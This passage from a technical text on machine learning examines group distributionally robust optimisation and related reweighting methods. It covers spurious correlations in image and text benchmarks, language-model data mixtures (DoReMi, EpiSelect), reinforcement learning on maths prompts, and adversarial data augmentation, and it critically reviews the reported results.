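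Regularisation helps by preventing the model from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Neither ERM nor group DRO could then fit every training example, and they misclassified different ones. On Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. Worst-group test accuracy was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds, and 37.8% and 86.7% on CelebA. A stronger penalty didn't help the language model on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

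### Allowing for group size

Even a regularised model generalises worse on small groups, as the gap of 15.4 points on the smallest Waterbirds group showed. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of this gap to each group's loss before the adversary compares them:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{g}\left\{\hat{\ell}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

Here ℓ̂_g is the training loss on group g, n_g is the number of examples in it, and C is a constant chosen on validation data. The best value for Waterbirds was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group, with 56 photographs, and 0.03 to the loss of the largest, with 3,498. The two adjusted losses are equal only when the smallest group's training loss is 0.23 lower than the largest group's.

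The added term doesn't depend on θ, so it changes the group weights but not the gradient of any one group's loss. Adding it to ERM would therefore do nothing. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. With C = 4, the small groups improved while the larger ones got worse.

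### Balancing the groups instead

Group DRO adjusts its weights throughout training. A simpler approach is to fix them in advance so that each group counts equally, either by sampling the groups equally often or by discarding data until all groups are the size of the smallest. In principle, fixed weights can produce a higher worst-case loss than minimax training. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex problem with two data points in which the minimax model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. For convex losses, some fixed weights do produce the minimax model under mild conditions, but finding them is as hard as solving the minimax problem itself.

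Idrissi and colleagues tested how much this matters. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and dataset, ran each setting five times, and chose the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Median minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 39 |
| Sampling groups equally | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 33 |
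| Cutting groups to equal size | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 39 |

The ERM row casts the most doubt on the earlier results, because with careful tuning ERM comes within 2 points of group DRO on Waterbirds and within about 7 on CelebA. The third row is also surprising. Cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 photographs leaves 224 of the original 4,795, yet fine-tuning on this subset, less than 5% of the data, gave the highest figure in that column. Among the methods that use group labels, the differences on the two image datasets are not statistically significant. Idrissi and colleagues wonder whether these benchmarks are too easy, or whether the reweighting methods waste most of the data.

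Group DRO does have a clear advantage on MultiNLI. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the model has to learn features other than the shortcut to classify most of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation. Balancing removes the correlation completely but discards about 96% of the pairs, while group DRO can adjust the weights according to the losses.

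Subsampling the groups also depends less on regularisation, since discarding examples can remove the ones that determine the decision boundary. With weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by 1.5 points for subsampling and by 10.3 points for group DRO.

More recent work on text has found similar results. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, assembled nineteen methods, including group DRO, for data whose source predicts the label. In one of their examples, clinical notes come from two hospitals, one of which deliberately collected more cases of substance abuse. Removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline.

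### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing still trains the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this is often unnecessary, because ordinary training already learns the useful features but gives them too little weight.

They tested this by replacing the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. An ERM model trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A model trained without any photographs of birds on mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% on the normal images and 94% on the grey ones. A model trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so relying on backgrounds had barely reduced the other two models' ability to recognise birds.

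The remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces only the final linear layer of the trained network. The new layer is fitted by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues take this set from the validation data, repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. The method has only one hyperparameter to tune, and retraining takes minutes.

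DFR's worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI. The same paper gives 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO. So DFR roughly matches group DRO on images with less compute, but falls 3 points short on MultiNLI, again the dataset where the adversary seems worth using. The comparison isn't quite even, because DFR trains on the labelled validation examples while group DRO only tunes on them. However, DFR needs no group labels for the training set.

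The method fails if the network never learned the useful feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case with images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly and was far easier to learn, they couldn't recover the vehicle from the network's features with high accuracy, but they could when the correlation was 99%. A few counterexamples in the training data may therefore be enough for the network to learn the useful feature, even if they are far too few to correct the final layer.

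### When a group has eight images

These benchmarks have at least 56 examples in each training group, and CelebA has more than a thousand. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) studies smaller groups. It applies several corrections to each of its biased image classifiers, which were trained from random initialisation. Eight of the nine test cases had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each minority group. The ninth was a medical dataset of about 1,500 images with larger groups.

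Given the true group labels, group DRO raised the unweighted average of the group accuracies in all nine cases. Across the cases, the mean of this average rose from 64.7% to 71.3%, and mean worst-group accuracy rose from 22% to 48%. DFR reached 68.8% and 36% on the same two measures. Results varied widely between cases. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 53.9% on tissue slides from two hospitals, but lowered it from 7.3% to 4.8% on faces with a misleading watermark.

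The design put both methods at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already fitted most of their training data, so the losses were close to zero from the start. For DFR they reused training images, usually 32, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues recommend held-out data. DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7% on the medical dataset, where it had 93 images per group and the network still made errors on them. The study is therefore better evidence about repairing a trained model with very little data than about training with group DRO from the beginning.

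Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates altered images to fill the small groups, did best, with means of 84% and 63%. It used no group labels, but a second classifier, trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert. Bender is also one of the method's developers.

Choosing between models was a problem for every method that relied on group accuracy. With two validation images in a group, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a long search over hyperparameters will eventually find a model that gets both right by luck. Delzer and Bender think group DRO's results were steadier than those of some other methods partly because it had few hyperparameters to search.

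Giving a small group more weight also doesn't make its examples more varied. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that group DRO treats the training examples as an accurate picture of each group. They put a Wasserstein ball around every group, so the adversary alters individual examples as well as choosing the weights. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) addresses the same weakness and introduces versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the minority groups themselves change between training and testing.

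### When nobody has labelled the groups

Group labels cost money, and someone has to suspect a shortcut before it can be labelled. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of shortcuts. Two classes and one yes-or-no shortcut give four groups, and two classes with three such shortcuts give sixteen, many of them nearly empty. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists this among the basic limits of such methods.

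The adversary can weight individual examples, but the previous section gave reasons to doubt this approach. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 73.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for CVaR training (standard deviation 7.1 points), well below the tuned ERM result.

Another option is to infer the groups from a model's errors. Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from 2021, first trains an ERM model briefly. It assumes that this model relies on the shortcut, so the examples it misclassifies are mostly ones where the shortcut fails. It then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats each misclassified example many times. Idrissi and colleagues tried between 4 and 100 repetitions. The first model is also likely to misclassify mislabelled examples, and JTT would repeat those just as often.

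JTT originally scored 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA and 72.6% on MultiNLI. In Idrissi and colleagues' rerun, JTT averaged 74.1% over four datasets, hardly better than ERM at 73.5%. Sampling the classes equally often, which needs no group labels, averaged 76.2%.

Even these methods usually rely on group labels in the validation set to choose hyperparameters and when to stop training, and these labels matter more than those in the training set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. *SAGE* (2026) lists JTT on CelebA at 81.1% with validation labels and 40.6% without them. In the same comparison, DISC reaches 88.7% on Waterbirds with no group labels at any stage, so labels aren't necessary on every dataset.

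Spread Spurious Attribute, another method in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, also works with only a small labelled set. It uses the labelled validation examples to predict the groups of the training examples. It scored 89.0%, 89.8% and 76.6% on the three datasets, close to group DRO with full labels.

Inferred group labels can do harm when they are wrong. Delzer and Bender tried to infer the groups by clustering heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. This worked almost perfectly on synthetic squares but gave no usable labels in four of the nine cases. In one case based on the hospital slides, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with true labels but lowered it to 38.6% with inferred ones.

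### When one group takes all the weight

Because each update multiplies the weights, a group that stays harder than the rest can end up with nearly all the weight. If its loss exceeds another group's by 1 at every step, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of exp(η) per step. With η = 0.01, the ratio reaches 100 to 1 after about 460 steps. If the learner can reduce that loss, the weights will shift back. If it can't, perhaps because the group contains many wrong labels, it keeps training almost entirely on data it can learn little from.

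A KL penalty towards equal weights sets a limit. Suppose the adversary maximises Σ q_g ℓ_g minus α times the KL divergence from equal weights. The derivation in the previous section then gives weights proportional to exp(ℓ_g/α), however long training lasts. For the four losses in the worked update:

| α | Weights |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.18, 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.11, 0.13, 0.25, 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.26, 0.30 |

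The adversary includes the penalty in the running update by raising the old weight to the power 1 − ηα before multiplying it by exp(ηℓ_g). This gradually erases the effect of old losses. As α grows, the method approaches training with equal weight on every group.

Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, used such a term for chest scans. Their first task was to detect COVID-19, with 1,222 training scans grouped by the four hospitals they came from. The second was to distinguish three diseases and healthy lungs, with 734 training scans in eight groups, one for each combination of gender and diagnosis. The group of women with squamous cell carcinoma had five training scans. The scores are averages of F1, which combines precision and recall.

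| Training | COVID-19 task | Four-class task | Women with squamous carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss (no groups) | 0.827 | 0.777 | 0.46 |
| Group DRO, α = 0 | 0.817 | 0.804 | 0.53 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.759 | 0.33 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.3 | 0.726 | 0.787 | 0.38 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.64 |

Johnny and colleagues conclude that α = 0.5 strikes the right balance between protecting the worst group and keeping average performance stable. The scores don't support this conclusion well. On the COVID-19 task, α = 0.1 does slightly better than no penalty and α = 0.3 does much worse. On the four-class task, both values do worse than no penalty. Johnny and colleagues also give one score per setting and no measure of variation between runs, which could be large with five training scans in the hardest group.

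Johnny and colleagues add the KL penalty to the learner's loss, but the penalty depends only on the group weights, which the learner's gradient step doesn't change. Their formula for updating the weights doesn't contain α. If the code follows the equations, the penalty can't affect the weights or the gradients, so something else must have caused the differences between the rows. To prevent collapse, the penalty has to be part of the adversary's update.

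The study also has the opposite problem, because its weight update counts a group's loss as zero whenever the group is missing from the batch. With random batches of eight, a group of five scans among 734 would be missing about 95% of the time, and its weight would shrink each time, however badly the model did on it. Drawing every batch evenly from the groups, or leaving the weights of absent groups out of the update, would avoid this.

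## Reweighting the training data of language models

The training text of a language model comes from many domains, such as web pages, patents and chat logs, and group DRO can use these domains as its groups. The model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, and its loss is the cross-entropy of those predictions. Some domains are simply less predictable than others. The next word of a chat is usually harder to guess than the next word of a patent, however good the model is. If P_d is the distribution of text in domain d, the average loss of a model p_θ on that domain has two parts:

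$$\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[\ell_\theta] = H(P_d) + \mathrm{KL}(P_d \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy H(P_d) is the lowest loss any model could reach on domain d, and training can reduce only the KL divergence between P_d and the model's distribution. An adversary that maximises raw loss therefore tends to give more weight to high-entropy domains, even when the model has nothing left to learn from them.

### Excess loss over a reference model

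Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, compare the learner with a second model instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on the existing mixture of domains.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO. The adversary uses the exponentiated-gradient update from the previous section, but applies it to the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's.
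3. Average the adversary's weights over the whole run, sample a new dataset in those proportions, and train a much larger model on it in the ordinary way.

The second step solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_d \alpha_d \, \mathbb{E}_{P_d}[\ell_\theta - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

where the domain weights α_d sum to 1. Both losses contain the same entropy, so it cancels. The idea is close to the reducible loss of Mindermann and colleagues, applied to whole domains instead of single examples.

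Here is one update with invented losses, equal starting weights and a step size of 1:

| | Chat logs | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy's loss | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Reference model's loss | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Excess loss | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| New weight, using raw loss | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| New weight, using excess loss | 0.43 | 0.57 |

An adversary using raw loss gives more weight to the chat logs, although the reference model does only slightly better on them than the proxy. With excess loss, it gives more weight to the patents, where the reference model's results show that a lower loss is possible. If the proxy matches the reference model's loss on both domains, both excess losses reach zero and the weights stop changing. The raw losses would still differ by 1.5, so an adversary using them would keep shifting weight to the chat logs.

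Like reducible loss, excess loss can be small because the reference model also does badly, for instance on patents if its training data contain very few of them. Xie and colleagues partly address this by repeating the procedure with a reference model trained on the new mixture. Their algorithm also sets each token's excess loss to zero if it is negative, before averaging. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference's on half the tokens and 0.5 lower on the rest, the average excess loss is zero, but the adversary receives 0.25. A domain can thus gain weight because the two models do better on different tokens, even if neither is better overall.

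### What DoReMi improved

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the training mixture for a model with 8 billion. Their main dataset was the Pile, a public collection of text in 22 domains. The two small runs took 8% of the compute needed for the large one. DoReMi raised the share of general web text (Pile-CC) from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%.

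The reweighted mixture raised average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the Pile's default mixture. The model trained on it matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. It had lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) in all 22 domains, including those that were given less weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, while extra text from the domains in between also helps with the others. Using only the proxy's raw loss, or only the reference model's, did not produce the same gains.

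These results concern the mixture, not the proxy model that trained against the adversary. DoReMi discards the proxy, which performed poorly at larger sizes. The table gives log perplexity, so lower is better.

| Model with 1 billion parameters | Worst domain | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| Ordinary training, DoReMi mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 |

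The proxy did worse than the ordinary model even on its worst domain, which group DRO is meant to protect. With 280 million parameters, it had done better than the ordinary model in 19 of the 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the weights are applied, since the proxy multiplies each domain's loss by its weight, while the final model draws more or less text from the domain. The mixture also changed with the proxy's size. The 1-billion-parameter proxy gave the largest increase in weight to a different web dataset, OpenWebText, and its mixture helped the 8-billion-parameter model less.

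Later tests were less favourable. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama, another text collection. No existing method they tested, including DoReMi, consistently beat sampling every domain equally, which needs no extra training runs. On at least one combination, an existing method was 6.9 perplexity points worse than equal sampling. The comparison used average perplexity, which DoReMi doesn't directly optimise because it minimises the worst excess loss.

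Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to the implicit assumptions in each method about how training on one domain affects the loss in another. DoReMi's update corresponds to assuming that training on a domain reduces the loss only in that domain, in proportion to its excess loss. Their method, Aioli, estimates these effects during training and beat equal sampling on all six combinations, by an average of 0.27 perplexity points.

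The choice of baseline also matters. On GLaM, a dataset with eight domains, Xie and colleagues compared DoReMi against equal domain weights rather than a hand-chosen mixture. After one round, DoReMi's accuracy on the tasks was only comparable to the baseline's, although after a second round it matched the accuracy of weights tuned on those tasks. Part of the large gain on the Pile may therefore reflect a poor default mixture.

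### One domain that beat the selection methods

The results in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) cast further doubt on the Pile as a test. The paper compared selection methods on a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, which has 17 domains and takes 41% of its tokens from Pile-CC. Models with 124 million parameters performed very similarly whichever method chose their data, and the share of Pile-CC that a method chose predicted how well its model performed. A model trained on Pile-CC alone outperformed one trained with adaptive data optimisation (ADO), a leading method that forecasts how quickly the loss on each domain will fall.

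If one domain is the best choice throughout, a benchmark can't show whether a method adapts well. This also makes DoReMi's gain harder to interpret, because the method's main change was to give Pile-CC much more weight. The new result makes it plausible that the gain came from more web text, but doesn't prove it, because the model sizes and evaluation tasks differ.

Su and colleagues' own method, EpiSelect, avoids the problem of unpredictable text without a reference model. It uses an estimate of epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a model can extract from data with limited compute:

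$$\hat{S}(t) = \sum_{s \le t} \big(L(s) - L(t)\big)$$

L(s) is the loss at step s, so the sum is the area between the loss curve and its current level. Random noise scores close to zero because its loss never falls, and repetitive text scores low because its loss falls almost at once. Text on which the loss keeps falling for a long time scores high. EpiSelect fits a curve to each domain's past losses, predicts how much the total score would rise with more text from each domain, and samples more often from the domains with the largest predicted gains. The method favours text from which the model is likely to improve rather than text on which it does badly, so it involves no adversary.

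To compare methods properly, Su and colleagues moved to the Common Pile, which has 30 sources, the largest making up about 14% of the data. They trained each model on about 15 billion tokens and tested it on ten tasks without further training. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Data selection | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
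|---|---|---|
| In proportion to domain size | 38.7 ± 0.5 | 42.2 ± 0.2 |
| ADO | 39.4 ± 0.2 | 42.8 ± 0.2 |
| EpiSelect | 39.5 ± 0.3 | 43.3 ± 0.1 |

EpiSelect beats ADO by 0.1 points at the smaller size, well within the variation between runs, and by 0.5 at the larger one. Su and colleagues describe the tasks as out-of-distribution because training didn't target them, but the experiment doesn't vary the size or kind of shift. It also leaves out group DRO. The results show that choosing domains carefully can help a little, but the experiment doesn't test whether choosing them adversarially helps.

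### Grouping prompts by recent success

Language models also learn by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where nobody may have divided the problems into domains. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group prompts by how well the learner has recently done on them. Their method, Prompt-GDRO, adds an adversary to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples several answers, four in these experiments, and gives each a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It then converts the rewards to advantages:

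$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The advantages replace the raw rewards in the policy-gradient update, and Prompt-GDRO multiplies them by a weight that depends on the prompt's bin. The bins use pass@8, which is 1 if at least one of eight answers is right and 0 otherwise, averaged over recent visits to the prompt. If the learner solves a prompt with probability p on each attempt, the expected value is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, so the bin boundaries translate into solve rates:

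| Bin | Recent pass@8 | Solve rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 10% | below 1.3% |
| 1–5 | 10–60% | 1.3–11% |
| 6–8 | 60–90% | 11–25% |
| 9 | 90% or more | above 25% |

A higher bin number therefore means an easier prompt. The paper states this convention, but one figure caption describes bin 0 as solved, and parts of the discussion call the highest bins the hardest. The difference matters because the adversary shifted its weight towards bins 6 to 8. By the stated definition, the learner usually solves these prompts within eight attempts but fails on most single attempts, so the adversary was not concentrating on the prompts with the most failures.

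Another difference from the bird groups is that these groups change as the learner improves. A duck in a wood stays in its group however well the classifier does, but a prompt leaves bin 0 as soon as the learner starts solving it. Bin 0's pass@8 is always below 10%, so progress can empty the bin but can't raise its accuracy much. Group DRO's guarantee covers mixtures of fixed groups, whereas here the uncertainty set changes with the groups throughout training.

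### What the adversary's loss measures

The weight of each bin is the exponential of a running average of its loss, multiplied by a step size of 0.65. For a single prompt with n answers, the loss before the first gradient step on a batch is

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j + \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The KL term measures how far the learner has moved from its starting model, and β is 0.001. The advantages cancel out because subtracting the mean reward makes them sum to zero. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three have advantages of −0.58 each. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero. The average is zero in both cases, so this part of the loss is the same however often the learner fails.

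Later gradient steps on the same batch can make the first term non-zero, because the learner's probabilities have changed since it sampled the answers. The term then depends on how the update moved the probabilities of better and worse answers, so it still doesn't measure the failure rate. The KL term is also a weak signal, since a difference of 10 between two bins would change the ratio of their weights by less than 1%.

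Panaganti and colleagues also list a setting that divides a bin's loss by its share of the batch, so that common bins don't dominate. For a bin with 1% of the prompts, this multiplies the loss by 100. The weights may therefore depend more on how rare a bin is than on how hard it is. The paper's theory describes an adversary that responds to each bin's loss, but after this rescaling, a high weight doesn't necessarily mean that the learner does badly on that bin.

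Using the failure rate instead would put the most weight on bin 0, where all four answers are wrong about 95% of the time or more. In those cases the advantages are zero, so a large weight has no effect.

### Reported gains and the missing test of shift

The same paper introduces Rollout-GDRO, which changes how many answers the learner samples per prompt in each bin and leaves the prompt weights unchanged. The number can range from 2 to 12, with an average of four. The method varies this number because some bins give noisier gradients. If v_b is the variance of the gradient from one answer in bin b, the total noise is lowest when the number of answers is proportional to √v_b. With two equally common bins whose variances are 1 and 9, the best split is 2 and 6 answers, which reduces the average variance from 1.25 to 1.0. The controller uses a reward based on the loss above instead of these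 variances, so the derivation explains why varying the number of answers could help but does not show that the controller finds the best split.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on 14,100 maths problems. The table gives average pass@8 on the test benchmarks in per cent, with the relative gain over GRPO in brackets.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
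| 1.7 billion | 50.74 | 55.68 (+9.74%) | 56.14 (+10.64%) |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 (+13.13%) | 62.27 (+10.59%) |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 (+8.96%) | 67.75 (+9.20%) |

Prompt-GDRO's absolute gains are 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 points. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the table gives no variation between runs. The gains are large enough to take seriously, but they don't show that the adversary found the right prompts. A run that assigned the same weights to the bins in random order would help separate the effect of the adversary's choices from the effect of changing the size of the updates.

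The benchmarks differ from the training set, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, differs from it more than the maths competitions do. Prompt-GDRO raised accuracy on GPQA by 2.9, 5.3 and 1.6 points at the three model sizes. However, Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically evaluate distribution shift and that out-of-distribution generalisation was not a main aim. In a smaller study on the MATH dataset, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6%, which is evidence of better performance across groups within one benchmark.

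### Mixing domains when several models teach one

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses three teachers, specialised in maths, code and following instructions, to train one student with 3 billion parameters. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher for that prompt's domain scores every token of the answer. The loss is the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's predictions, and a scheduler sets how much training each domain gets.

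This November 2026 paper first applies ordinary group DRO, dividing each domain's loss by its value early in training, and finds three kinds of instability:

- **Noise changes the worst domain.** The domain with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. Leaving aside sudden spikes, the gap between the top two was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise on 54% of steps.
- **Spikes have lasting effects.** The code loss briefly rose to about 30 times its usual level. The weight on code went from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end, although code was no longer the worst domain. Because the updates compound, a single loss at 30 times its early level permanently multiplies that domain's weight relative to the others by about 2.5 at the step size of 0.03.
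- **High loss doesn't mean that a domain needs help.** The teachers' losses differ in scale, just as text domains differ in entropy. In a version that used the raw loss, code eventually received the whole budget, while instruction following, which had worsened most from its own best level, got almost nothing.

Dividing by the early loss puts the losses on a common scale but doesn't solve the last problem. Suppose the maths loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and then rises to 0.4, while the code loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and stays there. Group DRO still favours code because its loss is higher, although only maths is getting worse.

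Their method, RDS-MOPD, limits each new loss to within a factor of about 1.65 of its recent median, so a single spike has little effect. It then calculates a basic mixture afresh at each update, giving more to domains that still have a large gap to close and are closing it quickly. When the differences are small compared with the noise, this mixture stays close to equal shares. Finally, it tilts the mixture towards domains that have become worse:

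$$q_d \propto p_d \exp(\eta h_d), \qquad h_d = \min\!\left(\log\frac{\ell_d}{\ell_d^{*}},\; \log 2\right)$$

Here p_d is the basic share, ℓ_d is the smoothed loss and ℓ_d* is its lowest value so far. With η = 1, the tilt can at most double a domain's share. In the example above, maths gets the full factor of 2 and code gets no increase. The tilt uses excess loss again, but measures it against the student's own best loss instead of a reference model's. This needs no extra training run, but it doesn't protect a domain that never improved, because that domain has no earlier, lower loss to recover. A minimum share prevents the scheduler from dropping such a domain.

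The experiments compare RDS-MOPD with a fixed mixture, ordinary group DRO and two earlier schedulers, Open-MOPD and D³-MOPD. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Fixed | Open-MOPD | D³-MOPD | Group DRO | RDS-MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (maths) | 23.3 | 24.6 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 26.7 |
| AIME25 (maths) | 23.3 | 24.7 | 24.9 | 24.7 | 26.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 21.4 | 22.5 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
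| LiveCodeBench v6 | 21.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.4 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 21.0 | 23.7 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.1 |

RDS-MOPD does best on five of the six. The exception is IFBench, which its designers made out-of-distribution, with types of instruction that don't occur in the training prompts. On IFBench, RDS-MOPD beats the fixed mixture by 2 points but scores slightly below the other three adaptive methods. The comparison with group DRO also mixes two changes, because group DRO multiplied the losses while RDS-MOPD changed the number of training prompts from each domain. Xie and colleagues suspected that this same difference harmed their proxy.

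Removing one component at a time suggests that most of the benefit comes from handling noise. The average of the six scores fell by 0.6 points without the noise-dependent mixture and by 0.3 without the limit on spikes. It fell by less than 0.02 without the tilt towards worsening domains, which is the worst-case part of the method, as five scores dropped slightly and IFEval rose by 1 point. These are single runs compared with an average of three, so small differences mean little, but there is no clear sign that the worst-case objective itself improved the student.

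Chen and colleagues also tested a faulty teacher by adding random noise to the code teacher's scores from step 30, which raised the measured loss about 2.5 times. D³-MOPD cut code to 18% of the prompts, while RDS-MOPD kept it near a third, close to its mixture without the fault. RDS-MOPD also ended with lower losses on both maths and code. Its tilt still responded to the faulty scores as if the student were getting worse at code. The scheduler can't distinguish a bad teacher from a struggling student, and its protection comes from limiting the weight a domain can receive in either case.

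## Altering or generating images that raise the loss

An adversary that alters or generates images can produce a picture of a waterbird on land even if no training photograph shows one, which reweighting can't do. But the adversary can also produce images that no longer match their labels, so much of the work in designing one goes into restricting its output.

### Moving images through feature space

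Mądry and colleagues limit how much each pixel may change, which keeps labels safe but rules out most of the shifts that matter outside security, such as new weather or a different camera. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, measure distance in the network's features instead of in pixels. If g(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, the adversary starts from a training image x₀ with label y and looks for

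$$\max_{x}\; \ell(\theta; x, y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert g(x) - g(x_0)\rVert^2$$

The label stays fixed, and γ sets the penalty for moving an image's features away from the original ones. Images with similar features tend to show similar things, so the adversary can change many pixels with little penalty, for instance by colouring a grey digit, as long as the features change little.

However, the penalty uses the current learner's features. If a bird classifier already relies on backgrounds, a new background changes its features a great deal, so the penalty discourages the alteration that would expose the shortcut.

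When γ is large, the best move is small and easy to approximate. Let v be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. Moving the features by d raises the loss by about v·d, and the objective subtracts (γ/2)‖d‖² for the distance moved, so the best move is d = v/γ, which gains ‖v‖²/(2γ). Training on the altered images therefore resembles ordinary training plus a penalty on the loss's sensitivity to the features. With two classes and cross-entropy, the size of v is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the learner gives to the recorded label. The size of v is 19 times as large at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.95, so the penalty is 361 times as large. The adversary thus has most effect on images that the learner already gets wrong, including the mislabelled ones.

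The full procedure runs in rounds:

1. The learner trains for a fixed number of steps.
2. The adversary draws images from the dataset and changes their pixels by several steps of gradient ascent on the objective above.
3. The altered images join the dataset with their original labels, and the next round begins.

The original images stay in the dataset, unlike in Mądry and colleagues' procedure, so after the last round the learner trains on both the originals and all the altered images. Later rounds can also start from images that earlier rounds altered, which lets the adversary move further from the original data each time.

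### Early tests on digits and street scenes

Volpi and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on four other sets of digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent for γ = 1.

| Test set | ERM | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.3 | 28.4 | 30.6 | 33.5 |
| MNIST-M (digits over colour photographs) | 54.8 | 55.7 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
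| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| USPS (handwritten postcodes) | 78.9 | 77.8 | 77.2 | 76.8 |

Accuracy rose by about 4 or 5 points on the three sets that differ most from MNIST and fell slightly on USPS, which is very similar to MNIST. None of the 44 combinations of γ and number of rounds matched ERM on USPS, although many were within ERM's variation between runs. Volpi and colleagues attribute the drop to the worst-case objective, which leads the adversary away from the region where USPS lies.

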